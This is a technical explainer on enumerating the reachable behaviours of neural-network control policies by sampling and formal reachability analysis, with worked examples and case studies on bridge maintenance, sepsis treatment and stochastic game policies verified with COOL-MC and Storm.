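# Enumerating the Reachable Behaviours of Learned Control Policies by Sampling and Formal Reachability

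## Policies, closed loops and reachable states

A control policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what a controller observes. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. The policies that now control robot arms, drones and cars are often neural networks, which engineers train on examples or by trial and error instead of writing them by hand. Nobody can tell how the machine will behave just by looking at such a network.

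In control theory and computer science, reachability analysis works out which states a system can get into. It developed alongside model checking, which automatically proves that a system meets its requirements. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that computer scientists began to develop model checking for discrete systems in the early 1980s and extended it to continuous ones in the 1990s. They noted that industry still relied mostly on simulation and testing.

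Reachability analysis and simulation both study the policy together with the system it controls. Engineers call this combination the closed loop because each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action.

### Finite systems

A state is a description of the system at one moment, complete enough that also knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. The standard model for a system with finitely many states and random transitions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a table of probabilities P(s, a, s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s.

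*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on a program that computes exact probabilities for such models. Its example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the last throw of the die. Most throws either determine which fruit the player picks or move the raven. The player chooses a fruit only when the die shows a basket.

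A policy determines how actions are chosen, so the only remaining uncertainty is chance. The simplest kind, called memoryless, is a function π from states to actions. More general policies can depend on the whole history or choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. A robot rarely has access to its full state, so *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of learned policies for bridge maintenance, adds an observation function O, and the policy chooses the action π(O(s)) in state s. Two states that produce the same observation therefore get the same action, even if they require different ones.

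With the policy fixed, nothing remains to be chosen, and the model shrinks to a plain Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(O(s)), s′).

The closed loop of a finite system is the induced Markov chain. Under a memoryless policy, the chain has no more states than the decision process. If the policy depends on the whole history, each history becomes a separate state and the chain is infinite, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines it. A network with finite internal memory can still be modelled as a finite chain if the analyst includes the memory's contents in the state, which makes the state larger.

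Gross gives a four-state example small enough to work by hand. From state 0, action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, while action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.6. In state 1, only a0 is available, and it leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. State 2 is the goal, state 3 is a failure, and the system never leaves either.

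A run, or trajectory, is one sequence of states that the closed loop produces from one start. Under the policy that picks a0 in state 0, the run 0, 1, 3 has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and no other run ends in failure. Under the policy that picks a1, failure has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. (A behaviour, by contrast, is a whole class of runs that the analyst has chosen to count as the same, such as all runs that end in failure.)

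The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the allowed starts within the horizon, which is the number of steps the analyst looks ahead. If there is no limit, the set contains every state the loop can ever enter. In a finite chain, these are the states that can be reached by a path in which every step has positive probability. Over one step, the a0 policy reaches {0, 1, 2} and the a1 policy reaches {0, 1, 3}. Over two steps, both reach all four states, so their reachable sets are the same even though one policy fails almost five times as often as the other. A reachable set does not include how likely each state is, which matters a good deal when improbable states far outnumber probable ones.

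### Continuous systems

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so most robots have infinitely many states. The usual model in discrete time is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

where x(t) is a vector of state variables at step t, f is the dynamics (the physics, or a simulator's version of it), and w(t) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. Without the disturbance this reduces to a single function, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as g(x) = f(x, π(x)). The policy has disappeared into g.

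The analyst usually assumes only that w(t) lies in some known set W. No value in W counts as more likely than another. Let X₀ be the set of allowed starts. The reachable sets then follow one from another:

R₀ = X₀,  R_{t+1} = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_t, w in W }.

The set of states reachable within a horizon T is the union of R₀ to R_T. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use this scheme with a neural network as π. They call the system safe from a given set of bad states if none of the sets R₀ to R_T intersects that set.

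A cart moves along a straight track, and x is its position in metres relative to the centre. At each step the policy moves the cart halfway back to the centre, so π(x) = −0.5x, and a disturbance w(t) then shifts it by up to 0.1 metres either way. The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). If the cart starts anywhere within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 0.6 metres after one step, then within 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 after the next three, and the bound approaches 0.2.

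That exact calculation took one line because the system is linear and has one state variable. With a neural network in the loop, the exact reachable set generally cannot be computed. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains that this would take infinitely many simulations, one for each combination of starting state and disturbance sequence. Althoff and colleagues also explain that, for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable. This holds even for some systems that switch between modes and move at a constant rate within each, although a finite time horizon makes the question decidable in some cases. Analysts therefore use approximations, and the kind of approximation determines what they can prove.

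### What a run proves and what an enclosing set proves

Suppose the cart is simulated from x = 1 with a disturbance of +0.1 and lands at 0.6. The position 0.6 is then reachable, and the run is a witness that anyone can replay from the same start and disturbance. The states on any collection of simulated runs form an under-approximation of the reachable set, meaning a subset of it. If one of those states is a collision, the run containing it proves that the policy can cause a collision.

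If no sampled run reaches a given state, that state may still be reachable. A million runs that all land within 0.6 metres do not prove that 0.61 is unreachable, because an untested starting state or gust might lead there. Akinwande and colleagues write that sampling scales well enough for wide industrial use but cannot give formal guarantees.

Proving that a behaviour is absent requires an over-approximation, which is a set that provably contains every reachable state and perhaps others. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) builds one by bounding the actions that the policy can output over a region of states, and then assuming that the policy might take any of those actions from any point in the region. Over the starting interval from −1 to 1, the cart's policy outputs actions between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the extremes gives a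 next position between −1.6 and 1.6.

The true range is −0.6 to 0.6, so this enclosure is very loose. It allows for a cart at 1 metre moving further out, which never happens under the policy. Suppose there is a wall at 1.2 metres. The cart cannot hit it, but the enclosure includes that position, so the analysis is inconclusive.

We can now cut the starting interval into twenty pieces of 0.1 metres and treat each separately. From the outermost piece, 0.9 to 1.0, the policy outputs between −0.5 and −0.45, and the next position lies between 0.3 and 0.65. No other piece gives a next position farther from zero, so the combined enclosure runs from −0.65 to 0.65 and no run can hit the wall in this step. This takes twenty calculations instead of one. The enclosure still includes the strip between 0.6 and 0.65, which no run can reach.

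Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania explain that over-approximation can prove a system safe, while simulation can prove it unsafe. The result is inconclusive if the simulations find no violation or the over-approximation includes unsafe states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for a violating run falsification and the search for a proof that none exists verification. The two questions differ logically by a single negation, but falsification is much easier in practice because it can stop at the first violation and needs fewer assumptions about the system.

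A method is sound if every conclusion it yields is true of the model. A sound over-approximation therefore contains every reachable state. If this enclosure satisfies a safety requirement, the exact closed loop satisfies it too, as *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all conceivable states is a sound over-approximation of any system, but that set is useless for verification. Tight enclosures are harder to compute, and a sound method can fail to verify a safe system when its enclosure is too loose.

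A result about the model f may not hold for the real system. If f leaves out a patch of ice, a proof about f does not cover a robot that encounters one, and a simulated collision may be an artefact of the simulator. Althoff and colleagues describe a partial remedy called conformance checking, in which the engineer checks that the model can reproduce everything recorded from the real system and widens its uncertain inputs or parameters where it cannot. Gross warns readers not to rely on the absolute figures in his bridge study, because he constructed the deterioration rates artificially.

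### Why learned policies are hard to analyse

Much of this difficulty would remain if an engineer had written the policy by hand. Learning adds to it, first because learned networks are large. Even the toy network in the first code example of Li and colleagues, with one input, two layers of 16 units and one output, has 321 adjustable numbers. Each of its 32 inner units passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible on-off patterns, though only a tiny fraction of them can occur because the network has just one input. Networks that control real robots are thousands or millions of times larger.

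The numbers also have no structure that a person can read. An engineer can find and check the branch of a hand-written controller that handles a blocked path, but a trained network has no such branch, and Gross observes that its internal complexity hides the reasoning behind each decision. Manganaris and colleagues add that learned policies generalise poorly to unfamiliar conditions and that small adversarial changes to the input can mislead them. This makes reachability harder to assess, because good behaviour in one state is weak evidence about the state next to it.

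Camera inputs also make the closed loop hard to analyse. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and the analyst needs a model of how each one depends on where the robot is. Methods that compute enclosing sets also need highly accurate system models, and Manganaris and colleagues find that they have succeeded mostly in small simulated settings with quadrotors, simplified cars or a point mass that accelerates along a line. The computation these methods require grows steeply with the number of state variables.

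Feedback can compound a policy's errors. Many robot policies learn by imitation, from recordings of an expert. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves the robot into a state that the expert seldom visited, where the policy has little training and makes a further error. An offset of one millimetre that grows by 10 per cent per step reaches about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

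*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this kind of exponential growth can occur even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and when expert and learner are both simple. In one of its experiments, sending no control input did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because the errors of the passive system did not accumulate. The theorem establishes only what can happen on some systems, and the paper also gives evidence that richer policy representations reduce the effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust a network just because its error on recorded data is low. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on the expert's own states from the error along a closed-loop run, which can be exponentially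 larger.

DAgger, a standard remedy, runs the learned policy, has the expert give the right action for the states the policy visited, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. It can correct the policy only in states visited during those runs.

### A robot in a corridor

We compare methods using one invented example, in which a policy drives a robot down a corridor towards a goal. Chance events such as wheel slip determine which of three routes the robot takes, so the induced Markov chain splits soon after the start.

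| Route | Probability | Number of states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | about 40 | goal |
| B | 0.099 | about 40 | goal |
| C, a cluttered side room | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | the robot may get stuck in some states |

The side room has so many states because the robot can stand at many positions and angles among the clutter and can push some of it around. The probabilities in the table are properties of the closed loop. The analyst does not know these probabilities in advance, and does not know that the side room exists.

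## What counts as one behaviour

Suppose a robot takes 20 steps, its wheels either grip or slip at each step, and nothing else varies. It then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible runs. An analyst who asks only whether the robot hits a wall sorts these runs into two classes. Another who counts the slips gets 21 classes, from 0 slips to 20. A third who records the step of the first slip also gets 21 classes, but different ones. The largest of these contains half of all runs, while the largest class by slip count contains 184,756.

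Counting a policy's behaviours requires first choosing a labelling, a rule that gives every run one label. A behaviour is the set of all runs with the same label. (Manganaris and colleagues use the word for a single sequence of states, which would make each of the million runs a separate behaviour.) The labelling defines the conceivable behaviours, some of which may contain no runs. Enumerating the reachable ones means finding which contain at least one run of the closed loop, and one such run is enough to prove that a behaviour is reachable.

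### Four labellings

The coarsest common labelling records which marked states a run enters. If the analyst marks some states as "goal" and others as "wall", a run that touches a wall on its way to the goal gets the label {wall, goal}. With n marks there are at most 2ⁿ labels. The label omits the order of events, so a robot that reaches the goal and then rolls back into the wall gets the same one.

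To keep the order, analysts use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A version called signal temporal logic also allows time limits and comparisons between measured quantities and thresholds. One formula for a racing car is

G( off track → F[0,60] on track ).

A run satisfies the formula if, whenever the car is off the track, it returns within the next 60 time steps. Every other run violates it. The time limit is useful because every simulated run ends, and a car that stays off the track for 61 consecutive steps has violated the formula whatever it does later. By contrast, Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two rooms infinitely often, and no finite run can prove that it does or that it doesn't.

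Two runs can also contain the same events in the same order but differ in the route or the pattern of actions. An analyst can define the routes by hand or use a clustering algorithm. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) takes the numbers that a policy's network computes from each observation, averages them over short time windows and sorts the windows into K clusters. Each run becomes a short sequence of clusters that ends in success or failure. The user picks K to set the level of detail.

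He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, grouped whole runs instead, using only starts that had triggered a bug in the policy. They measured how far apart two runs were after stretching them in time to line them up, then merged the closest groups until the distance reached a cut-off. These are the average numbers of groups at three cut-offs, each a fraction of the largest merging distance:

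| Simulated system | Cut-off 0.10 | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has about 1,030 behaviours or 57, depending on what counts as one behaviour, and nothing in the runs makes either number the right one. MountainCar's count hardly changes with the definition, which is some evidence that its runs fall into three or four separate groups.

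Finally, an analyst can label a run by where it would settle if it continued forever, such as at rest on the goal or circling it. A set of states that nearby runs approach and then do not leave is called an attractor. This labelling can group runs differently from the others, because runs that take very different routes can settle in the same attractor, and two runs that look alike for a hundred steps can settle in different ones. Finding the attractors requires separate methods.

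### Three meanings of "reachable"

Even with the classes fixed, "reachable" can have three meanings. It can mean that a behaviour is possible at all, which in a finite chain means that it has positive probability. It can also mean that the behaviour has probability at least ε. In the worst-case sense, it means that some sequence of disturbances from the allowed set W produces the behaviour.

Suppose a single wheel slip at the junction decides the robot's route in the corridor. A slip under 2 cm leads to route A, 2 to 4 cm to route B, and 4 to 5 cm to the side room, C. A larger slip would send the robot into a wall, but the induced Markov chain contains no slip above 5 cm. The engineer isn't sure that slips on this floor will stay within 5 cm, so sets W to all slips up to 6 cm.

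| Meaning of "reachable" | Behaviours on the list |
|---|---|
| Possible at all | A, B, C |
| Probability at least 0.01 | A, B |
| Possible under the worst slip up to 6 cm | A, B, C, wall |

A worst-case analysis covers only the slips included in W. If the engineer had set W to slips under 4 cm, the worst-case list would have been just A and B, and would have missed a side room that the robot can enter.

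The list for a given ε also depends on the labelling. If the wheels in the opening example slip half the time, independently at each step, each run has a probability of about one in a million. If each run counts as its own behaviour and ε = 0.00001, no behaviour is reachable, although one of them is certain to happen. The side room as a whole has probability 0.001, but if the analyst splits it by the robot's final state, the average piece has probability one in a billion.

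With continuous noise, the set of all possible states can be too large to be useful. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) give the example of a system driven purely by Brownian motion, which has the entire state space as its reachable set after any positive time. They therefore use a δ-probabilistic reachable set, a region that contains the state at time t with probability at least 1 − δ for every allowed initial state. Any region that contains such a set also qualifies, so they look for a small one.

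An engineer could also cut off the noise at some bound and do a worst-case analysis. In *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed this approach for a linear system with two state variables and no learned policy. If the noise exceeds the bound in 0.037 per cent of steps, the guarantee fails with probability about 4 per cent over 100 steps and 31 per cent over 1,000. Widening the bound until the noise almost never exceeds it makes the worst-case set two to three times as large as the probabilistic one.

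Random simulation can miss behaviours that are possible under the worst disturbance, even when W is the same. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a rover that misjudges its position in the dark. They computed the starts from which the worst errors could make a hand-designed controller crash, then simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each start on a grid. The random runs missed many of the unsafe starts, presumably because a crash requires a particular sequence of errors over many steps. The estimates stabilised within the first tenth of the samples, so a tester who took that as a sign to stop would have accepted a wrong result.

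Their other case is an aircraft that taxis by camera. Its controller was provably safe when W covered 99.68 per cent of the perception errors in a test set, but when W covered 99.7 per cent, the aircraft could leave the runway.

Success can also be possible for a policy without being likely. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports large gains from taking the best of up to five samples from a robot policy. The policy could often produce a successful action sequence, but did not reliably do so in a single run.

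### What the policy does and what the environment permits

All three lists cover the behaviours of one policy, and the environment usually permits more. In Gross's four-state example, the system can fail in its first step, but only under action a1, so the a0 policy can't produce that behaviour. The corridor might likewise have a fourth route, over a ramp, that this policy never takes but another would. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) points out that many environments admit several qualitatively different solutions, and that demonstrations typically cover only a sparse subset of them. An analyst who measures coverage against everything the environment permits may therefore report low coverage even when the list already contains every behaviour of the policy.

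This also affects what counts as a witness. If a tester overrides the policy's actions and steers the robot into a wall, the run shows that the environment permits a collision but is no evidence that the closed loop can produce one.

Unsafe starts differ in a similar way. Lin and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which in its standard form finds the starts from which no choice of actions can avoid failure under the worst disturbance. For a fixed policy, the unsafe set contains all of these and also the starts from which a better policy would have avoided failure.

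### Hard cases

Some runs fall between two classes. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left when it starts left of centre and on the right when it starts right of centre. If its path changes continuously with the start, there must be a start in between from which it hits the pillar or fails to get past it. A list containing only "left" and "right" omits this behaviour, which matters most. Learned policies can produce such in-between runs by themselves. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), for example, describes a policy that collapsed towards an average of the demonstrated ways of doing a task.

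Signal temporal logic partly remedies this with a robustness value ρ, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and zero on the border. For the rule "always stay below 90 km/h", a run that peaks at 102 has ρ = −12. The analyst can keep ρ along with the label and treat runs near zero as a separate class.

A policy with internal memory causes a different problem, because the robot can act differently on two visits to the same place. For example, a robot might always drive from the start to a junction J, look into an alcove, return to J, and then drive to the goal because it remembers having looked. An analyst who records only positions sees the robot leave J once for the alcove and once for the goal, and gives each move probability 0.5. In the resulting chain, the robot drives straight to the goal half the time, which it never does in reality, and the only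 run that occurs has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the analyst includes the memory in the state, J becomes two states with one exit each, and the true run has probability 1. One bit of memory at most doubles the number of states, but robot policies with learned latent memory, such as those in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), have much more memory to include. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their graphs, whose edge probabilities depend only on the current cluster. As an alternative, they offer a tree of whole histories, which keeps different orders separate but grows with the number of orders.

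A labelling can also be too coarse to show a new failure. With only the labels "crash" and "no crash", a run that wastes energy or takes a long detour gets the same label as a good one. He and colleagues trained a rival policy on the tested policy's own recorded runs and found, on average, 2,518 starts per environment from which the rival earned more reward. *Understanding Multimodality* describes a policy that had lost all but one of the demonstrated ways of doing its task but still succeeded in 85 per cent of runs, so the loss was hard to detect from its success rate.

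"Failure" can also be too coarse a category. *DISEIL* (2026) split the failures on Push-T, a task in which an arm pushes a block to a target, into three kinds: the block arrives almost upside down, the arm never makes proper contact, or the arm leaves the block at the wrong angle. The selection criterion gave three kinds most often, but the number varied from round to round.

An analyst can refine a labelling afterwards, but only if the complete runs have been kept. It also helps to check what the software omits. By default, Bauer and colleagues prune tree branches that fewer than 2 per cent of runs follow, so the side room in the corridor, at 0.1 per cent, would normally be missing from the drawing even if the robot had entered it.

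### Checking a regulator's rules on sampled runs

A regulator can often watch a robot but not inspect its network. *ROVER*, by Sakano, An and colleagues, proposes a procedure for this situation. The regulator writes rules in plain language, translates them into signal temporal logic and computes ρ for each rule on each sampled run. For each rule, the regulator reports how many runs satisfied it, the worst ρ, the average ρ among violating runs and an overall score across all runs. The regulator also weights the rules by importance. The designer, who has access to the policy, then changes the training reward and retrains, and the regulator tests again.

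Sakano and colleagues tried this on two learned policies, one for the video game *Mario Kart* and one for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. In the game, they kept the conditions the same for all 100 runs, so the runs differed only because of the policy's own randomness.

| Rule | Runs satisfying it, before → after retraining | Worst ρ, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
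| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: do not accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| TurtleBot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| TurtleBot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| TurtleBot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 43.8 percentage points, but the percentages in the table give 39.5. The difference comes from the rule on sharp turns, where the gain is 27 points but a caption lists it as 53.

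It is also unclear how much of the TurtleBot's gain came from the rules. Its original policy was under-trained, at 500 episodes, and the retrained one had a few hundred more. A comparison with a policy trained just as long on the old reward would have helped separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra training. On a real TurtleBot, the retrained policy drove a smoother path than the original, though it turned more often than in simulation.

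The track rule improved most, from 8 to 99 per cent, but its worst ρ stayed at −19, in the one run that still violated it. The retrained policy can therefore still leave the track and fail to return in time, though much less often. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address coverage or rare events, so there is no estimate of how much other behaviour the 100 runs missed.

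## Listing every state a policy visits

If the system has finitely many states and the analyst knows every transition probability, a program can list every state the closed loop can enter. It searches a graph in which the policy determines the edges.

1. Put the initial state on the frontier, the list of states that the search has found but not yet explored.
2. Take a state s off the frontier and run the policy on its observation to get the action π(O(s)).
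3. Look up every state s′ with P(s, π(O(s)), s′) > 0 and record the transition and its probability. If s′ is new, add it to the frontier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frontier is empty.
5. Pass the recorded states and transitions, which form the induced Markov chain, to a probabilistic model checker.

In the four-state example with the policy that picks a0, exploring state 0 adds states 1 and 2 to the frontier, and exploring state 1 adds state 3. States 2 and 3 lead only to themselves, so the frontier is empty after four queries to the policy.

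The search finds every reachable state. If it missed one, some path from the initial state to the missed state would contain a first state that is not on the list. But the state just before it is on the list, so the search explored that state and added all its successors, including the supposedly unlisted one. The search also ends, because it explores each state only once.

Step 3 treats a successor with probability 0.001 the same as one with probability 0.9. When the search reaches the junction in the corridor, it adds the first state of the side room along with those of routes A and B. The search only works if the program can look up all the successors of a state. A simulator that returns one random successor at a time isn't enough, so the analyst describes the system in a modelling language such as PRISM, specifying the probability of every outcome of every action.

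### From the list to probabilities

Let p(s) be the probability that a run from state s eventually fails. It is 1 in the failure states and 0 in states from which no path leads to failure. Everywhere else,

p(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) p(s′),

where the sum runs over all successors s′. In the four-state chain, p(1) = 0.2 and so p(0) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14, the same figure as before.

The equations also work if the chain has loops. Suppose in some state the robot stays where it is with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Infinitely many runs end in failure, because the robot can stay put any number of times first, but the probability p that it eventually fails satisfies p = 0.5p + 0.1, so p = 0.2.

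Storm, the model checker in the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, solves such equations numerically. Papers in this area call the results exact because they involve no sampling, although *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) notes that a small numerical error remains. Storm can also check properties written in PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way.

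### Why one policy gives a smaller graph

In 2022, Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez released COOL-MC, a program that builds the induced Markov chain of a neural network policy in this way and passes it to Storm. COOL-MC needs only the network's output in each state, so it works for networks of any size or architecture.

The full decision process contains the successors of every available action. Following one policy removes the transitions of all the other actions, along with any states reachable only through those actions. The table compares the full process with what remains under one policy for three models from the 2022 paper and two case studies from 2026.

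| Model | Full process: states / transitions | Under the policy: states / transitions | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 / 39,608 | 252 / 507 | 5 s |
| Stock trading | 14,760 / 89,506 | 130 / 377 | 0.3 s |
| Avoiding two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 / 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 / 29,256,683 | 3,106 s |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 / 112,821 | 717 / 35,045 | not reported |
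| Maintenance of three bridges | 156,579 / 50,915,203 | 27,856 / 227,468 | 51 s, including checking |

The taxi policy enters only 3 per cent of the states in the full process, but the policy in the obstacle model rules out very few states, presumably because the obstacles move by themselves. The induced chain has 1,000,000 states, which is the number of ways to place one agent and two obstacles on 100 squares (100 × 100 × 100). The policy still removes three-quarters of the transitions, which let Storm handle the induced chain, although it ran out of memory on the full process.

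The 2022 paper also includes an example called Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid of 16 icy squares and often slips sideways. The trained policy falls into a hole with probability 0.18. It can fall into only one of the four holes, and only from one neighbouring square. In his later study of weight-space programming, Gross computed that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so almost none of that risk is avoidable.

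### Maintaining three bridges

In the bridge study, Gross modelled three bridges with condition ratings from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Each year for 20 years, the policy chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge. Its budget refills every four years.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States built | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51.1 s |
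| A bridge becomes critical | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.000117% | 27,033 | 56.6 s |

The budget runs out in about one run in 850,000. A tester would need to simulate that many runs, on average, to see it happen once, while listing every state the policy visits gave the probability in under a minute.

Gross also checked the full process and found that the lowest achievable probability is zero for each of the four events. A policy could therefore keep every bridge in the model from becoming poor, so the 3.55 per cent comes from what the trained policy learned.

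He then labelled each state with the action the policy takes there. None of the 27,856 states had the label "do nothing on all three bridges", which proves that the policy never skips maintenance entirely in this model.

Another test altered the policy's input so that the year given was always one of the last four. The probability of failure rose from 3.55 to 7.54 per cent. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to save on maintenance near the end, since its training reward ignored any failure after year 20. The 7.54 per cent applies only to the altered closed loop, but the increase is good evidence that the policy uses the year in this way.

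### Treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient model was built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Most of its 717 states each represent a cluster of similar patients, and its 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

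All 717 states remain reachable under the policy, but the number of transitions falls by 69 per cent. The states probably remain reachable largely because the initial state leads directly to the various conditions in which patients arrive, and no treatment decision can affect who is admitted.

Patients survive with probability 0.8751 under the policy, which is the highest value any policy can achieve in the model. The lowest is 0.633. This is unsurprising because training began with a copy of the optimal policy, and a filter then replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

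In the induced chain, the policy has a 0.54 probability of giving the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point, and a 0.10 probability of giving the maximum dose of both. About 22 per cent of patients survive without receiving either treatment.

Gross also tested which inputs the network relies on. In 93.4 per cent of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore be continuing earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition, and it could fail on patients whose past doses are a poor guide to how ill they are, which cannot be seen from the survival figure alone.

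### Policies that choose at random

Many learned policies output a probability π(a | s) for each action and then draw one at random. The search in step 3 must then follow every action with positive probability, and the transition probabilities become weighted sums:

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example in which the policy picks "up" in state A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to state B with probability 0.2. No other action the policy can pick in A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) builds the chain the same way for policies trained by quantum reinforcement learning.

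Following only the most probable action in each state is an approximation that takes less computation. Gross and Spieker compared it with the actual stochastic policy and with the full decision process, for which the result is the highest probability any policy can achieve.

| Model and event | Most probable action only | Actual stochastic policy | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
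| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The approximation gives the right probability in two of these cases but not in Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall. There it indicates that the policy never collides, when in fact the policy is certain to collide eventually.

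The result of 1.0 means that a collision will eventually happen, but collisions may still be rare, because the question has no time limit. If the chance of a collision within the next 100 steps is always at least 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one forever is zero. A question with a time limit, like the 100 steps in Avoidance, would be more informative. If the robot always takes the most probable action once it leaves training, the smaller chain is the correct model of its closed loop.

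The stochastic policies reached as many states as the full process in all three models. Neural networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so following one policy may exclude no states. Listing the states was also much slower than building the full process, because the program had to run the network in every state. However, the full process only gives bounds on what any policy could do. It can't show that a particular policy gets the chicken in Freeway across the road 70 per cent of the time.

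### What a complete list proves

A complete list contains every reachable state and no others, and the recorded transitions include a path to each one. The list is therefore both an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the reachable set. Only a complete list shows whether each behaviour is reachable and also gives its probability.

Listing every state a policy visits also catches errors that an average over states would hide. In the weight-space study, Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks. In one task, the network drove a taxi that had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the model's states. A revision raised that share to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement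 fell to 0. The first network's mistakes did no harm, mostly because they were in states the taxi never reached. The revised network made far fewer mistakes, but at least one was in a state the taxi did reach.

A list of states built for one query can be incomplete for another, because COOL-MC saves time by no longer exploring a run once the query is decided. This is why the query about poor bridges needed only 5,174 states. Any reachable states later in the run are left off the list. Gross found that six of his taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When he changed the model to require three jobs, two of the six completed them with probability 0. Their errors came after the second job, where the first search had stopped. An analyst who wants every reachable state therefore needs to turn off this shortcut or choose a query that cannot be decided early.

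### Cost and state explosion

The search queries the policy once per state, so its running time depends on the number of reachable states and not on their probabilities. At 1 millisecond per query, routes A and B in the corridor take 0.08 seconds together. The side room's million states take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The search spends almost all of its time on a route that the robot takes once in 1,000 runs. If the side room had a billion states, listing them would take about 11.6 days.

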